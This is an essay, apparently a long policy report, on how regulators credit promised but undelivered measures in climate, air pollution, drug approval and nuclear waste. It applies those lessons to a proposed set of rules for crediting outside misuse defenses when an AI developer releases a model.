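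If experts disagree, a reviewer who wants the lowest average loss can average their probabilities. If half say 60% and half say 100%, the average is 80%. The Finnish study argues that nobody could justify probabilities for future removal, so it compares plans based on pessimistic and optimistic assumptions instead. For an AI release, the pessimistic plan gives the promised defense no credit.

In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list dislike of unknown odds among the effects that may support acting before the science is settled. They also warn that people can exploit a lack of evidence to promote their own interests. A developer has a reason to quote a high chance that a defense will succeed, and a rival that wants to delay the release has a reason to quote a low one.

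Better records won't remove all of the uncertainty. Attackers will respond to the defense, perhaps with models that don't exist yet, so its chance of holding up may not resemble that of any earlier defense. A sudden improvement in AI could also help attackers get past the screening while also making their attacks more dangerous. If the excess risk in the small model were 12 units instead of 10 whenever the defense failed, the best restriction at an 80% chance would rise from 2.55 to 3.2.

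## How regulators credit measures that are not yet in place

Regulators usually can't reliably estimate the chance that a promised measure will work. Most of their rules therefore limit what a promise can count toward, or make someone prepare for its failure, instead of discounting it by a calculated amount. These rules have a mixed record. Climate policy has several, and others cover air pollution, nuclear waste and new medicines.

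### Separate targets for cuts and removal

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has to cut its net emissions to 40 million. It can plan to emit 60 million and remove 20 million, but if the removal fails completely, the country misses its target by 20 million. With separate targets for emissions and removal, it might have to cut emissions to 45 million and remove 5 million. If that removal fails completely, the country misses by only 5 million, and if removal goes better than expected, it still can't emit more than 45 million.

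Ampah and colleagues think requiring emission cuts and near-term removal separately but at the same time could help prevent mitigation deterrence while still letting removal grow. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, also recommend fixed interim targets for each. A government that wants a single carbon market can get a similar result by lowering the limit on emissions. If it expects companies to buy 10 million tonnes of removal credits, it issues 10 million fewer emission permits, so the removal adds to the cuts.

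Few companies have set separate targets for carbon removal. Net Zero Tracker's *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025) counted 1,245 large listed companies with net-zero targets. About a third of them planned to use nature-based removal, such as replanting forests or restoring peatland, but only 4% had set clear, separate targets for removal. So more than a quarter planned to use nature-based removal without a separate target for it.

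The case for separate targets therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Separate targets also leave a loophole, because a government that expects a lot of removal can set an easier emissions target. But critics can at least see that target and ask why it isn't tougher.

People who don't set amounts for emission cuts and carbon removal usually say that the world must "do both". *Beyond ‘doing both’* sorts such statements from vague to precise. Carbonfuture, which runs a marketplace for removal, is near the vague end because it only compares the task to turning off a tap and unplugging the drain. The insurer Axa is clearer because it puts emission cuts "first and foremost". But a company could meet that description whether it cut emissions by 95% or by 60%.

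According to the article, people who write about removal should state when emissions should fall and in which sectors, as well as by how much. One of its good examples is the Club of Rome's call to end unabated coal use by 2050 and cut oil and unabated gas by 60% to 90%. ("Unabated" means that nobody captures the carbon dioxide.) Even this range is wide, because a 60% cut leaves four times as much oil and gas in use as a 90% cut. The article acknowledges that careful wording can't prevent mitigation deterrence by itself, and it also supports separate targets.

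### Limits on how much a promise can count

A less drastic option is to keep one net target and cap the removal that counts toward it. The *European Climate Law* (2021) requires the European Union to cut net emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, and limits the contribution of removal to 225 million tonnes. The cap's stated purpose is to ensure that countries cut emissions enough by 2030.

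The cap of 225 million tonnes limits only how much net removal counts toward the EU's 55% target. A separate EU law on land use sets a 2030 target of 310 million tonnes of net removal. If forests and other land absorb that much, the last 85 million tonnes won't count. According to a Council of the EU note, the cap matched the European Commission's estimate of what existing commitments on land use would deliver. Governments could therefore count the removal they had already committed to, but they couldn't make the tougher 55% target easier to meet by promising more.

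A cap is much less useful when removal falls short of it. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3012* (2024), on certifying carbon removal, lawmakers acknowledged that Europe's land had been absorbing less carbon in recent years. If it absorbs only 150 million tonnes in 2030, emissions will have to be 75 million tonnes lower than if it absorbs the full 225 million. It will be too late to make those cuts by the time the final figure is known.

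In March 2026, lawmakers amended the climate law to set a 2040 target of cutting net emissions by 90%, but did not repeat the cap on removal. They did limit international credits, which pay for climate projects in other countries, to 5% of the EU's 1990 net emissions, and they told the Commission to base its proposals on a "realistic contribution" from removal. But the proposals must ensure that any shortfall in removal is not "at the expense of other economic sectors", while member states may still use surplus natural removal to offset emissions elsewhere in their economies.

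This treats good and bad years differently. Suppose a country plans for its forests to absorb 100 units a year, and they absorb 120 in half of the years and 80 in the other half. The country lets factories emit the extra 20 in good years but doesn't make them cut more in bad years. The forests absorb 100 units on average, as planned, but emissions are on average 10 units higher than planned. The EU's overall target is still binding, so the detailed legislation will have to settle who makes up the difference.

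Air-pollution rules have used a cap too. In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed states to count emerging and voluntary measures in their clean-air plans, but normally for no more than 6% of the cuts they needed. With a limit like this, a regulator doesn't have to estimate how likely each measure is to work. If all the uncertain measures fail but the rest of the plan works, it still delivers at least 94% of the required cuts. The weakness is that the same limit applies to excellent new measures and hopeless ones.

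### Credit only after delivery

The EU's certification rules are stricter than a cap, because an operator gets no units until the removal has happened. Before a project starts, the operator submits a plan with the amount it expects to remove, and an independent auditor checks it. Passing this audit earns a certificate but no units. An auditor then has to return at least every five years to verify what the project has actually removed. Only after that does a registry issue units, each worth one tonne:

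units = tonnes removed − tonnes that would have been removed anyway − emissions the project caused

If a project stores 1,000 tonnes, but 100 of those would have been stored anyway and the project causes 200 tonnes of emissions, it earns 700 units.

The last term deals with rebounds, including indirect ones such as forest clearing. The rules also don't count a project as permanent removal if it uses the captured gas to extract more oil. Only one person or company can use a unit at any time, which guards against the double counting behind imagined offsets.

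Stored carbon can escape, so the operator is liable for any loss during the monitoring period. Operators can cover this liability with insurance or by contributing to a shared reserve. Units for carbon in forests, soils or long-lasting products expire when the monitoring ends. The law then treats the carbon as released, even if it is still stored, unless the operator extends the monitoring. For products such as timber buildings, monitoring must last at least 35 years.

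These certification rules are too new to have much of a record. The European Union (2026) has adopted a further regulation under its power to set certification methods, but its central registry isn't due until the end of 2028. Participation is voluntary. The rules apply to projects, not to governments' climate plans, so the EU can still assume that removal will grow when it sets its 2040 target.

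Crediting removal only once it is delivered also doesn't stop people from substituting it for emissions cuts. Höglund and colleagues calculate that if permanent removal cost $200 a tonne, offsetting a litre of petrol would cost about 50 cents, or roughly a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Many drivers might accept that and keep their petrol cars. The removal would be real, but the world would need more of it than if those drivers had switched to electric cars. Höglund and colleagues would at least require fossil emissions to be offset with permanent storage, so that nobody could offset petrol with a forest that might burn down.

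*The Carbon Removal Obligation* (Bednar, 2025) proposes a way to credit carbon removal before it is delivered while keeping the emitter responsible for it. A company that emits a tonne now would take on an enforceable duty to remove a tonne later, and would pay a charge for as long as the carbon stayed in the air. The company that gains from the delay would then also bear the cost if the removal didn't happen.

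A regulator cannot easily ensure that the company will still be able to pay in 30 years. It could demand a cash deposit at the start, but this would tie up money that could build removal plants. Bednar prefers to treat the obligation as a financial debt. The proposal is detailed but untested in practice, and the debt may go unpaid if the company fails.

### Work that has already begun

Some patients are too ill to wait for complete evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works. A cancer drug might win approval because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. In return, the company has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

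Accelerated approval gives a drug credit for evidence that doesn't exist yet, and that evidence can arrive late or be unfavorable. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company defended the drug, and the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for 12 years, including four after the trial found no benefit.

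In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA gained a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Starting the trial before approval shortens the time that patients take a drug before anyone has confirmed that it works. If a four-year trial begins two years before approval rather than on the day of approval, patients wait two years for the answer instead of four. A company will also find it harder to drop a trial that has already enrolled hundreds of patients than one it has only planned. But enrollment doesn't show whether the drug works, so the rule mainly protects against delay and neglect.

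### Fallback measures in Los Angeles

Southern California has tested a rule that gives credit for measures before they are in place and requires a fallback. Ozone, a component of smog, forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapors from engines and industry. The Clean Air Act requires states to show how their polluted areas will meet federal ozone limits by a deadline.

Section 182(e)(5) of the Clean Air Act lets the areas with the worst smog count on pollution controls that nobody has developed yet. A state can't use this option for cuts required in the first ten years. It must also make an enforceable commitment to adopt fallback measures if the new technology falls short, and must submit those measures at least three years before the technology is due. If the area then misses a requirement because the technology failed, EPA must make the state carry out the fallback measures.

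The Los Angeles region, home to more than 17 million people, relied heavily on this option. According to EPA (2024), California committed to cutting the region's nitrogen oxides by 2023, with 141 tons a day coming from defined measures and another 241 tons a day from new technology. New technology therefore accounted for 63% of the promised cuts, more than ten times the share that EPA's 2004 policy normally allowed for emerging and voluntary measures. When EPA approved the plan in 2012, California had not yet written the fallback measures and had only committed to do so by 2020.

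A later version of the plan relied on new technology for a smaller reduction, 108 tons a day. But this was almost all of the 113 tons that the state still had to cut, perhaps because it had already adopted the easier measures.

At the end of 2019 California submitted what it called a contingency measure plan. It contained no measures to use if the new technology failed. Instead, it described other ways to find the 108 tons:

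| Source of the cuts | Tons a day | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| State and local measures | 24–26 | Agencies had adopted some and expected to adopt others |
| Extra subsidies for cleaner vehicles and equipment | 15 | Someone had to provide the money |
| Trucks, ships, trains and aircraft under federal authority | 67–69 | The federal government had to act |

Some of these promises depended on money the region did not yet have. It had estimated that it needed over $1 billion a year for subsidies and had raised $200 million to $300 million. It hoped that a sales tax could supply $1.4 billion a year, but state lawmakers first had to pass a bill allowing the tax onto the ballot, and voters then had to approve it. Even the first row included 4.2 tons a day from correcting an earlier over-commitment on ships, a correction that did not make the air cleaner.

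In February 2024, EPA proposed to reject the plan because it had no real fallback and because a state can't assign cuts to the federal government. By then the plan was four years old, the 2023 date for the new technology had passed, and the deadline for meeting the ozone limit was less than five months away. A good fallback would have been hard to put in place in the time left.

South Coast AQMD (2024), the region's air-quality agency, reasonably argued that it couldn't meet the limit unless the federal government dealt with the sources under federal control. By its figures, the region's nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen by 70% since 1997, while those from federal sources had fallen by only 15%. It also noted that EPA had taken on voluntary measures for the region in the past. But this argument is about who should have made the cuts, and a request to another government still isn't a fallback.

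A final rejection could have led to stricter permit rules for businesses and, as South Coast AQMD warned, the loss of billions of dollars in highway funding. Neither happened. California withdrew the plan after months of talks, and the three agencies replaced an enforceable commitment with signed letters of intent describing what each would do to reduce emissions. South Coast AQMD's *Contingency Measure Plan for 1997 Ozone Standard* (2024) states the agency's understanding that, with the plan withdrawn, EPA will not begin the countdown to sanctions. The size of the penalty may have contributed to this outcome, since a regulator may hesitate to impose sanctions that affect 17 million people over a missing document.

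In March 2026 EPA approved a more concrete fallback for California's San Joaquin Valley, another area with extreme smog (*Approval of Clean Air Plans; San Joaquin Valley, California*, 2026). It is based on the state's existing smog checks on cars. EPA approved it under the ordinary rules for contingency measures, which apply whether or not a plan relies on new technology, so the approval doesn't show that section 182(e)(5) works. But Los Angeles lacked a fallback of this kind, which the state runs itself and which requires no new technology.

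EPA's main mistake in Los Angeles was probably to accept the state's commitment to write the fallback measures later. The state got credit for the technology in 2012 and didn't have to show what would replace it for another eight years. If EPA had required the fallback measures before granting the credit, it would have learned much sooner that the state didn't have enough of them.

### Examining what happens if the promise fails

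Nuclear reactors produce waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States has never opened a permanent repository for the waste from its power plants. For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors on the expectation that there would be one. In 1984 it expected a repository by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it pushed the date back to the first quarter of the 21st century. In 2010, after the government had moved to abandon the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the NRC dropped the date and said a repository would be available "when necessary".

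New York and other states sued. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to examine the environmental effects if a repository was never built. The court also found that the agency hadn't properly studied the risks of leaks and fires from keeping spent fuel in pools at reactor sites for decades longer.

The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the ruling, requires agencies to study the consequences of their decisions but lets them go ahead afterward, so the ruling didn't require anyone to build a repository or stop using nuclear power. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licenses and spent two years on a new study, which covered the possibility that spent fuel would stay in storage indefinitely. It then resumed licensing, and in 2016 the same court upheld the new analysis.

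The NRC still licenses reactors without a repository, but it can no longer assume that one will be built. This rule is weaker than a cap or a fallback because it limits nothing. It is also the easiest of these rules to apply to a promise whose value nobody can estimate, because the regulator only has to describe what would happen if the promise failed. The NRC had twice revised its repository forecast without describing what would happen if no repository was built.

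### Whether such rules slow useful measures

Developers of a new technology often object that caution about its promises will hold it back. Höglund and colleagues call this "removal deterrence". They argue that worry about mitigation deterrence can block the development of carbon removal while emission cuts continue to miss their targets, leaving the world with too little of both.

This may well happen, but, like mitigation deterrence, it is hard to measure without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The decline in Europe's natural carbon removal isn't good evidence that the EU's cap discouraged removal, because EU law also sets a removal target higher than the amount the cap allows governments to count.

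Giving credit only after delivery creates a more practical problem, because the operator of a removal plant has to pay for equipment before earning any credits. Buyers can solve this by paying in advance. Companies have already signed contracts for future removal, which shows that a project can attract buyers long before anyone can claim the tonnes, though the market still depends on a few large buyers.

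The evidence of delay is clearer for medicines. In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that the FDA had declined to approve odronextamab, its treatment for two kinds of lymphoma. According to the company, the only obstacle was progress in enrolling patients in the confirmatory trials. The delay harmed patients who had run out of other treatments. Makena shows the harm from the opposite mistake, approving a drug too early, but these two cases are not enough to tell which mistake is more common.

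The NRC's two-year pause was also a real delay, although the agency could have avoided it by doing the study before a court told it to. The rule hardly slowed anything in Los Angeles, where the state received credit for about a decade and never had to carry out a fallback.

The effect of a rule depends on whether it restricts the promised measure itself or only the credit taken for it. The FDA's rule can keep the drug itself from patients. The EU's cap doesn't prevent anyone from planting a forest, and a removal plant can start work as soon as it is finished, whether or not a government may count the tonnes it removes. A rule that denied credit to a promised misuse defense would likewise delay a model's release but not work on the defense, unless the people building the defense needed that model.

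## Rules for crediting promised misuse defenses, applied to one release

No AI developer or regulator appears to have written a full set of rules for crediting promised defenses. The six rules below are a proposal, adapted partly from how regulators treat promised measures in other fields. They are easiest to judge against a particular release, so an example with invented numbers comes first.

### A release that passes only on promises

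A developer wants to sell access to a model with strong biology skills. After allowing for its own safeguards, it estimates that the release would add 100 units of expected misuse harm a year, and it will tolerate 40. Three outside defenses might lower the estimate:

| Defense | Where it stands | Cut in harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: order screening by the large DNA suppliers | It works, and outside testers have tried to beat it | 30% |
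| B: a national screening system that also checks who is ordering | The government has paid for it, and it should open in nine months | 40% |
| C: a network that detects outbreaks early | A minister has announced it | 30% |

Each percentage applies to the harm that the other defenses leave. If the developer counts all three, the release passes:

100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 29.4

If it counts only A, the release fails:

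100 × 0.7 = 70

Once B is working, the figure falls to 70 × 0.6 = 42, which is still slightly too high. The developer then has to cut the remaining harm by another 5%, to 39.9, for example by offering detailed laboratory help only to customers whose identity it has checked. The margin is so small that if B prevents 39% of the harm instead of 40%, the final figure is about 40.6 and the release fails again.

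If the developer released the model today, nine months before B is ready, it would exceed its tolerance for that period. At 70 units a year, expected harm over the nine months would be 52.5 units, while the tolerance allows only 30. The developer could not realistically make up the extra 22.5 units later. With B in place, expected harm would be 39.9 units a year, only 0.1 below the tolerance, so offsetting the excess would take 225 years.

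### Six rules and what they cost

1. Report the risk with and without promised defenses.
2. Credit a defense only if it works and someone has tested it against the threat in question.
3. Count each defense once across all developers.
4. Start the credit on delivery, and end it if nobody retests the defense.
5. Cap any earlier credit, and tie it to a fallback that binds the developer.
6. Give no early credit to a release that nobody can undo.

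Reporting both figures takes almost no work, and a developer that rejects every other rule could still do it. Readers would see 29.4 and 70 side by side and know that the decision depends on B and C. The easiest way around the rule is to hide a promise in the original 100, for example by assuming that a government already has the hospitals it plans to have in 2030. To prevent this, the developer should give a date on which everything it assumes about the outside world was true. Anthropic already sets such a date for its own safeguards in its risk reports, no more than 30 days before publication. Commey would also have a developer state the period its estimate covers, the groups of people affected and the events that would reopen the decision.

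Requiring a test is much more expensive. A has to stop people who have this model's help, so a trial in which students placed suspicious orders without that help wouldn't show that it can. At first, most defenses would get no credit under this rule, because current efforts to build resilience are "uneven and largely untested", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of those defenses surely do some good, so the developer's estimate will be too high until someone pays for the tests. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a test, but also to choose an easy one, so someone else should choose the testers, and the testers should publish how hard they tried.

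Counting a defense once matters when its capacity is limited. Suppose B depends on investigators who can look into 100 suspicious orders a week. If one model leads to 100 orders a week, B can deliver its full 40%. If five developers release similar models and the total rises to 300, the investigators can handle only a third, and B's protection falls to about 13%. The developer's figure then rises from 42 to about 61. A developer can't calculate this from its own records, so the rule requires developers to share estimates they would rather keep private. A developer could evade the rule by treating a limited defense as unlimited, or by giving a shared defense a different name.

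Credit should start when B screens the promised share of orders and passes a test, which may be months after its official opening. The credit should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless B passes again. A much more capable model should bring the retest forward. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any material change to its training, tools or method of release, and the defenses against it should be retested then too. The drawback is that a good defense can lose its credit because nobody has money for the next test. A developer could also pass the retest by testing against last year's attacks, so the testers need to look for new ones. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the people testing a developer's safeguards keep searching for new attacks after release, including on social media and black markets, and testers of outside defenses could do the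 same.

### A little credit in advance

The rule on early credit is an exception to the two rules that require a defense to work before it earns credit. It would apply only to defenses that already have funding and a delivery date, so C doesn't qualify. One possible cap is the US limit on emerging air-pollution measures, which is normally 6% of the required cut. The developer has to cut harm by 60 units, from 100 to 40, so under that cap it could claim at most 3.6 units in advance.

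That credit would lower today's figure from 70 to 66.4, which would not change the decision. The credit could matter after B arrives, when the developer is only 2 units over its tolerance. If the government has funded C and set an opening date by then, the developer could claim those 2 units early instead of restricting laboratory help. In return, it would commit to imposing the restriction automatically if C missed its date.

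For this to work, the restriction has to be ready and tested from the start. But then the developer could impose it immediately, and often should. Early credit is worthwhile only when the defense is nearly ready and the restriction would seriously inconvenience legitimate users.

The most likely evasion is a fallback that someone else has to carry out, like the federal cuts in California's smog plan. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* mentions a related objection, that companies' talk of resilience can pass responsibility to people downstream. A developer that wrote "hospitals will increase monitoring if C is late" would be passing its responsibility to hospitals.

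A developer can also rewrite a fallback that it has imposed on itself. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. Some measures that Anthropic had presented as unilateral commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a person who led the rewrite, defends the change. It says people could easily get the impression that the old policy required Anthropic to pause development unilaterally under some conditions, and it accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

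Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says they are "not hard commitments", though it will report on whether it meets them. Such goals can be useful, but a developer shouldn't receive credit for one before meeting it. A binding fallback needs an outside party that can enforce it, such as a regulator or a customer with a contract.

Open weights get no early credit because the developer has no fallback. This is hard on developers of open models, who have to wait while a competitor with a hosted service can release its model with a small credit. It also delays defenders who need a copy on their own computers. A developer might try to get around the rule by calling its release staged while fixing the publication date in advance. The earlier stages don't count as a fallback if the weights will go online on 1 September whether or not B works.

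### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the defenses fail independently, meaning that an attacker who gets past A is no more likely than anyone else to get past B. This is doubtful here because both defenses screen DNA orders, and a person skilled enough to fool one may be able to fool the other.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each defense either stops an attack completely or does nothing to it. The harm that remains then depends on whether the defenses stop the same attacks:

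| Which attacks the defenses stop | Harm left after A and B | Harm left after A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones, as far as possible | 60 | 60 |
| Independent | 42 | 29.4 |
| Different ones, as far as possible | 30 | 0 |

If A and B overlap as much as possible, B stops everything that A stops and a little more, so A adds nothing. The release would then still be well over the tolerance, even with three working defenses.

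*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into a chain of steps, which helps show where defenses overlap: someone acquires the means to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. A and B both act on the same part of the first step by making DNA harder to obtain. C acts later by helping doctors notice an outbreak. Fooling a DNA supplier doesn't make an attacker better at hiding an epidemic, so C is more likely than B to add its full share.

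Defenses that act at different steps aren't necessarily independent, since the same model might help with all of those steps. The best check is to test the defenses together and credit the combined result. A developer that doesn't do this should at least report the figure that assumes heavy overlap beside the one it prefers.

The projects can also fail together. If B and C depend on the same government budget, one round of spending cuts could delay both.

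### Three ways to release the same model

Under the rules, the form of access matters. Suppose that letting only vetted defenders use the model, on the developer's own computers, prevents 90% of the misuse that would follow a general release. Suppose also that publishing the weights raises the original estimate from 100 units to 130, because the developer loses its filters and monitoring. The tolerance is still 40.

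| Release | With A | With A and B | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, open to all customers | 70 | 42 | 29.4 |
| Hosted, vetted defenders only | 7 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Open weights | 91 | 54.6 | 38.2 |

The release to vetted defenders can start today without credit for any promised defense. The 90% is a guess, but the release stays within the tolerance as long as vetting prevents at least 43% of the harm. Testers should still check the vetting, because outside vendors' checks on Anthropic's contractors turned out to be much weaker than they sounded.

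In October, OpenAI described the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may give people who defend computer systems a temporary advantage. OpenAI wants these defenders to use that time to fix weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available. The same reasoning applies to the people building B, who might use the model to find orders their system would miss.

But the developer shouldn't move from vetted access to general release merely because nine months have passed. For cybersecurity, Commey suggests basing this decision on milestones that include tested patches, the number of systems protected and help for organizations that can't protect themselves alone. For DNA screening, the developer could require that B cover 95% of orders and that small suppliers be able to use it.

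A general hosted release has to wait for B and the further 5% cut. The developer can release sooner if it cuts the harm from 70 to 40 by itself, which means preventing 43% of the remaining harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes some of the tools the developer could use, including safeguards that block harmful use, monitoring, and a process for responding to incidents.

Strong restrictions also stop people who mean no harm. A filter that blocks half of all biology questions could prevent a lot of misuse but also make the model useless to a medical student. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is high and there is a targeted way to do it. A alone is clearly insufficient here, but the developer still has to find a restriction that affects dangerous requests much more than ordinary ones.

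The developer has to wait until all three defenses work before publishing the weights. Even then, the harm of 38.2 units a year passes by an uncomfortably small margin. If attackers learn to avoid detection and C's effect drops from 30% to 20%, the harm rises to 43.7 units a year. The developer should therefore leave a larger margin before publishing.

### When B is late

If the developer has followed the rules and waited, a delay to B costs it revenue and keeps a useful model from its customers, but doesn't expose anyone to extra misuse, because the general release hasn't happened. The vetted defenders can keep working, and the developer has a strong reason to help finish B.

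Suppose instead that the developer released the hosted model today because of B's promised 40%, and that B is six months late. The model then runs for 15 months with only A in place. The expected harm over that time is 87.5 units, compared with the 50 that the tolerance allows.

Commey lists four events that should trigger a review before the next generation of models: failure to deploy promised mitigations, the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards. For a hosted model that already exceeds its tolerance, this deadline is too late, because every month of delay adds about 5.8 units of harm when the tolerance allows 3.3.

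The developer in this example could act faster than the one-month correction in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because B's due date has been on the calendar all along. A reasonable schedule would be:

- **Three months after release:** the developer checks whether B has met its early milestones, such as hiring staff and signing up suppliers. If it hasn't, the developer prepares the restriction and warns its customers.
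- **Nine months after release:** if B hasn't passed its test, the restriction starts automatically.
- **Within the following month:** an outside reviewer checks whether the restriction has brought the harm below 40. If it hasn't, the developer withdraws the biology features or, if it can't separate them from the rest, the whole model.

The automatic start is the most important part. Without it, the model stays fully available while people argue, and the developer keeps earning money from it in the meantime. Under the schedule, the developer has the stronger reason to finish the review quickly.

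B might also open on time but prevent only 20% of the remaining harm. The figure would then be 56, and the developer would need a further cut of about 29%. A weak defense should therefore trigger the same review as a late one.

A developer shouldn't renew the credit when the project's managers announce that B will open in another nine months, even though they may be right this time. A developer that renews the credit whenever the date moves can keep the model available indefinitely without B, much as American regulators licensed reactors while the date for a waste repository kept moving.

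Far fewer options remain with open weights. Tse and colleagues recognize that most of them depend on the wider AI ecosystem. Websites that distribute models can remove copies and check the identity of people who download them. Companies that run open models for customers can watch for abuse. These steps may deter casual attackers.

They won't stop someone who has already saved a copy. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload modified versions, and that a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. The developer can warn DNA suppliers about the kinds of order to expect, spend its own money on finishing B and hold back its next model. Meanwhile, expected harm from the published model continues at 91 units a year, so a six-month delay adds 45.5 units, more than the tolerance for a full year.

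### Who could check

Different people hold the evidence for each rule, and the developer holds only some of it.

| What needs checking | Who could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The two risk figures | An outside reviewer who can read the full risk assessment | The developer often chooses the reviewer |
| Whether a defense works | A government institute or an independent laboratory | Realistic tests are expensive and soon out of date |
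| Whether developers have counted a defense more than once | A public body that sees all their estimates | Developers work in different countries and guard their data |
| Delivery and retesting | Auditors with access to the people who run the defense | Those people want it to look successful |
| The fallback | A regulator or contract partner | It needs the power to enforce the fallback |
| Whether the release can be undone | Almost anyone, for published weights | Outsiders can't easily tell whether a hosted model's weights are secure |

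Anthropic has some of the most detailed rules for outside review of a risk assessment. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they see a version of the assessment with almost nothing removed. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the reviewers.

But Anthropic commits to this review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The review can also finish after the company has made its decision. A late review of a hosted model may still lead to a correction, but a review of open weights has to finish before the weights are published.

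Checking an outside defense is harder because no single company runs it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how well a country could cope with AI misuse. These could include how quickly organizations install software patches, how much medicine the country has stockpiled for an attack, and whether DNA suppliers screen their orders.

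The researchers tried the method on Australia using public data. They found gaps in its stockpiles and screening, but they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough". They found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed scores, and up-to-date versions of much of the other information were hard to get. The method describes a country at one moment, so someone has to repeat it to keep the results current.

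Indicators like these can show that B exists and how many suppliers use it, but not that it prevents 40% of the harm. Estimating that figure requires testers who try to get past B, and a judgment about how closely they resemble real attackers. Even a careful checker might only be able to say that the figure is probably between 25% and 50%. With A in place, that would leave between 35 and 52.5 units of harm, which could be above or below the tolerance. A cautious reviewer would use 52.5 until better tests narrowed the range.

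Commey recommends recording which defenders received early access to a model and how long they took to turn it into working protection. Without these records, nobody can tell whether that access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

Some of this checking could begin without a new law. A company can publish its two figures, and an independent laboratory can test a willing DNA supplier. But preventing double counting probably requires a government or an international body, because no developer can make its competitors share their estimates.

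### Less careful competitors

Developers often object that strict rules hurt only those who follow them. If a careful company waits nine months for B, a less careful one may release a similar model and take its customers. Anthropic gives this as a reason for no longer promising to reduce its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would become less able to do safety research.

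This objection is serious and will sometimes be right, but it confuses the harm from attackers with the company's loss of business. Attackers can use the competitor's less protected model whether or not the careful company releases its own, so the delay gives them nothing. The company does lose revenue and influence by waiting, and its managers may reasonably count that as a reason to release. If they do, they should say so openly rather than pretend that B already works.

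The rules also take competitors' models into account once they are released. Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model after three months, and the careful company's release would then add only 40 units of harm a year instead of 100. With A in place, this falls to 28, and the company can release after three months instead of nine, without credit for any promise. At 70 units a year, the three-month wait prevented up to 17.5 units of harm.

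Small additions to risk from many companies can add up, and Anthropic has a sensible procedure for this. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

In April 2025, OpenAI set conditions for a similar situation in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful because they respond to an actual release, but they may not last because OpenAI has since begun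 rewriting the framework.

The objection is strongest when a careless competitor is six months behind. The careful company would wait six months, lose its lead and perhaps have less say over how the technology develops. Its vetted program would bring in some revenue and keep it in contact with defenders, but that probably wouldn't make up for delaying a general release. Nobody has measured whether losing careful developers' influence does more harm in the long run than their early releases would.

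Common rules would reduce this disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. Such a standard could include a rule on promised defenses, so that no company gained an advantage by counting B before it worked.

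A developer with a clear lead has much less excuse. No rival is about to release an equivalent model, so it loses less by waiting, and its release would add the most harm. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in part. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it defines "highly capable" as able to automate AI research, so the promise wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because of its biology skills.
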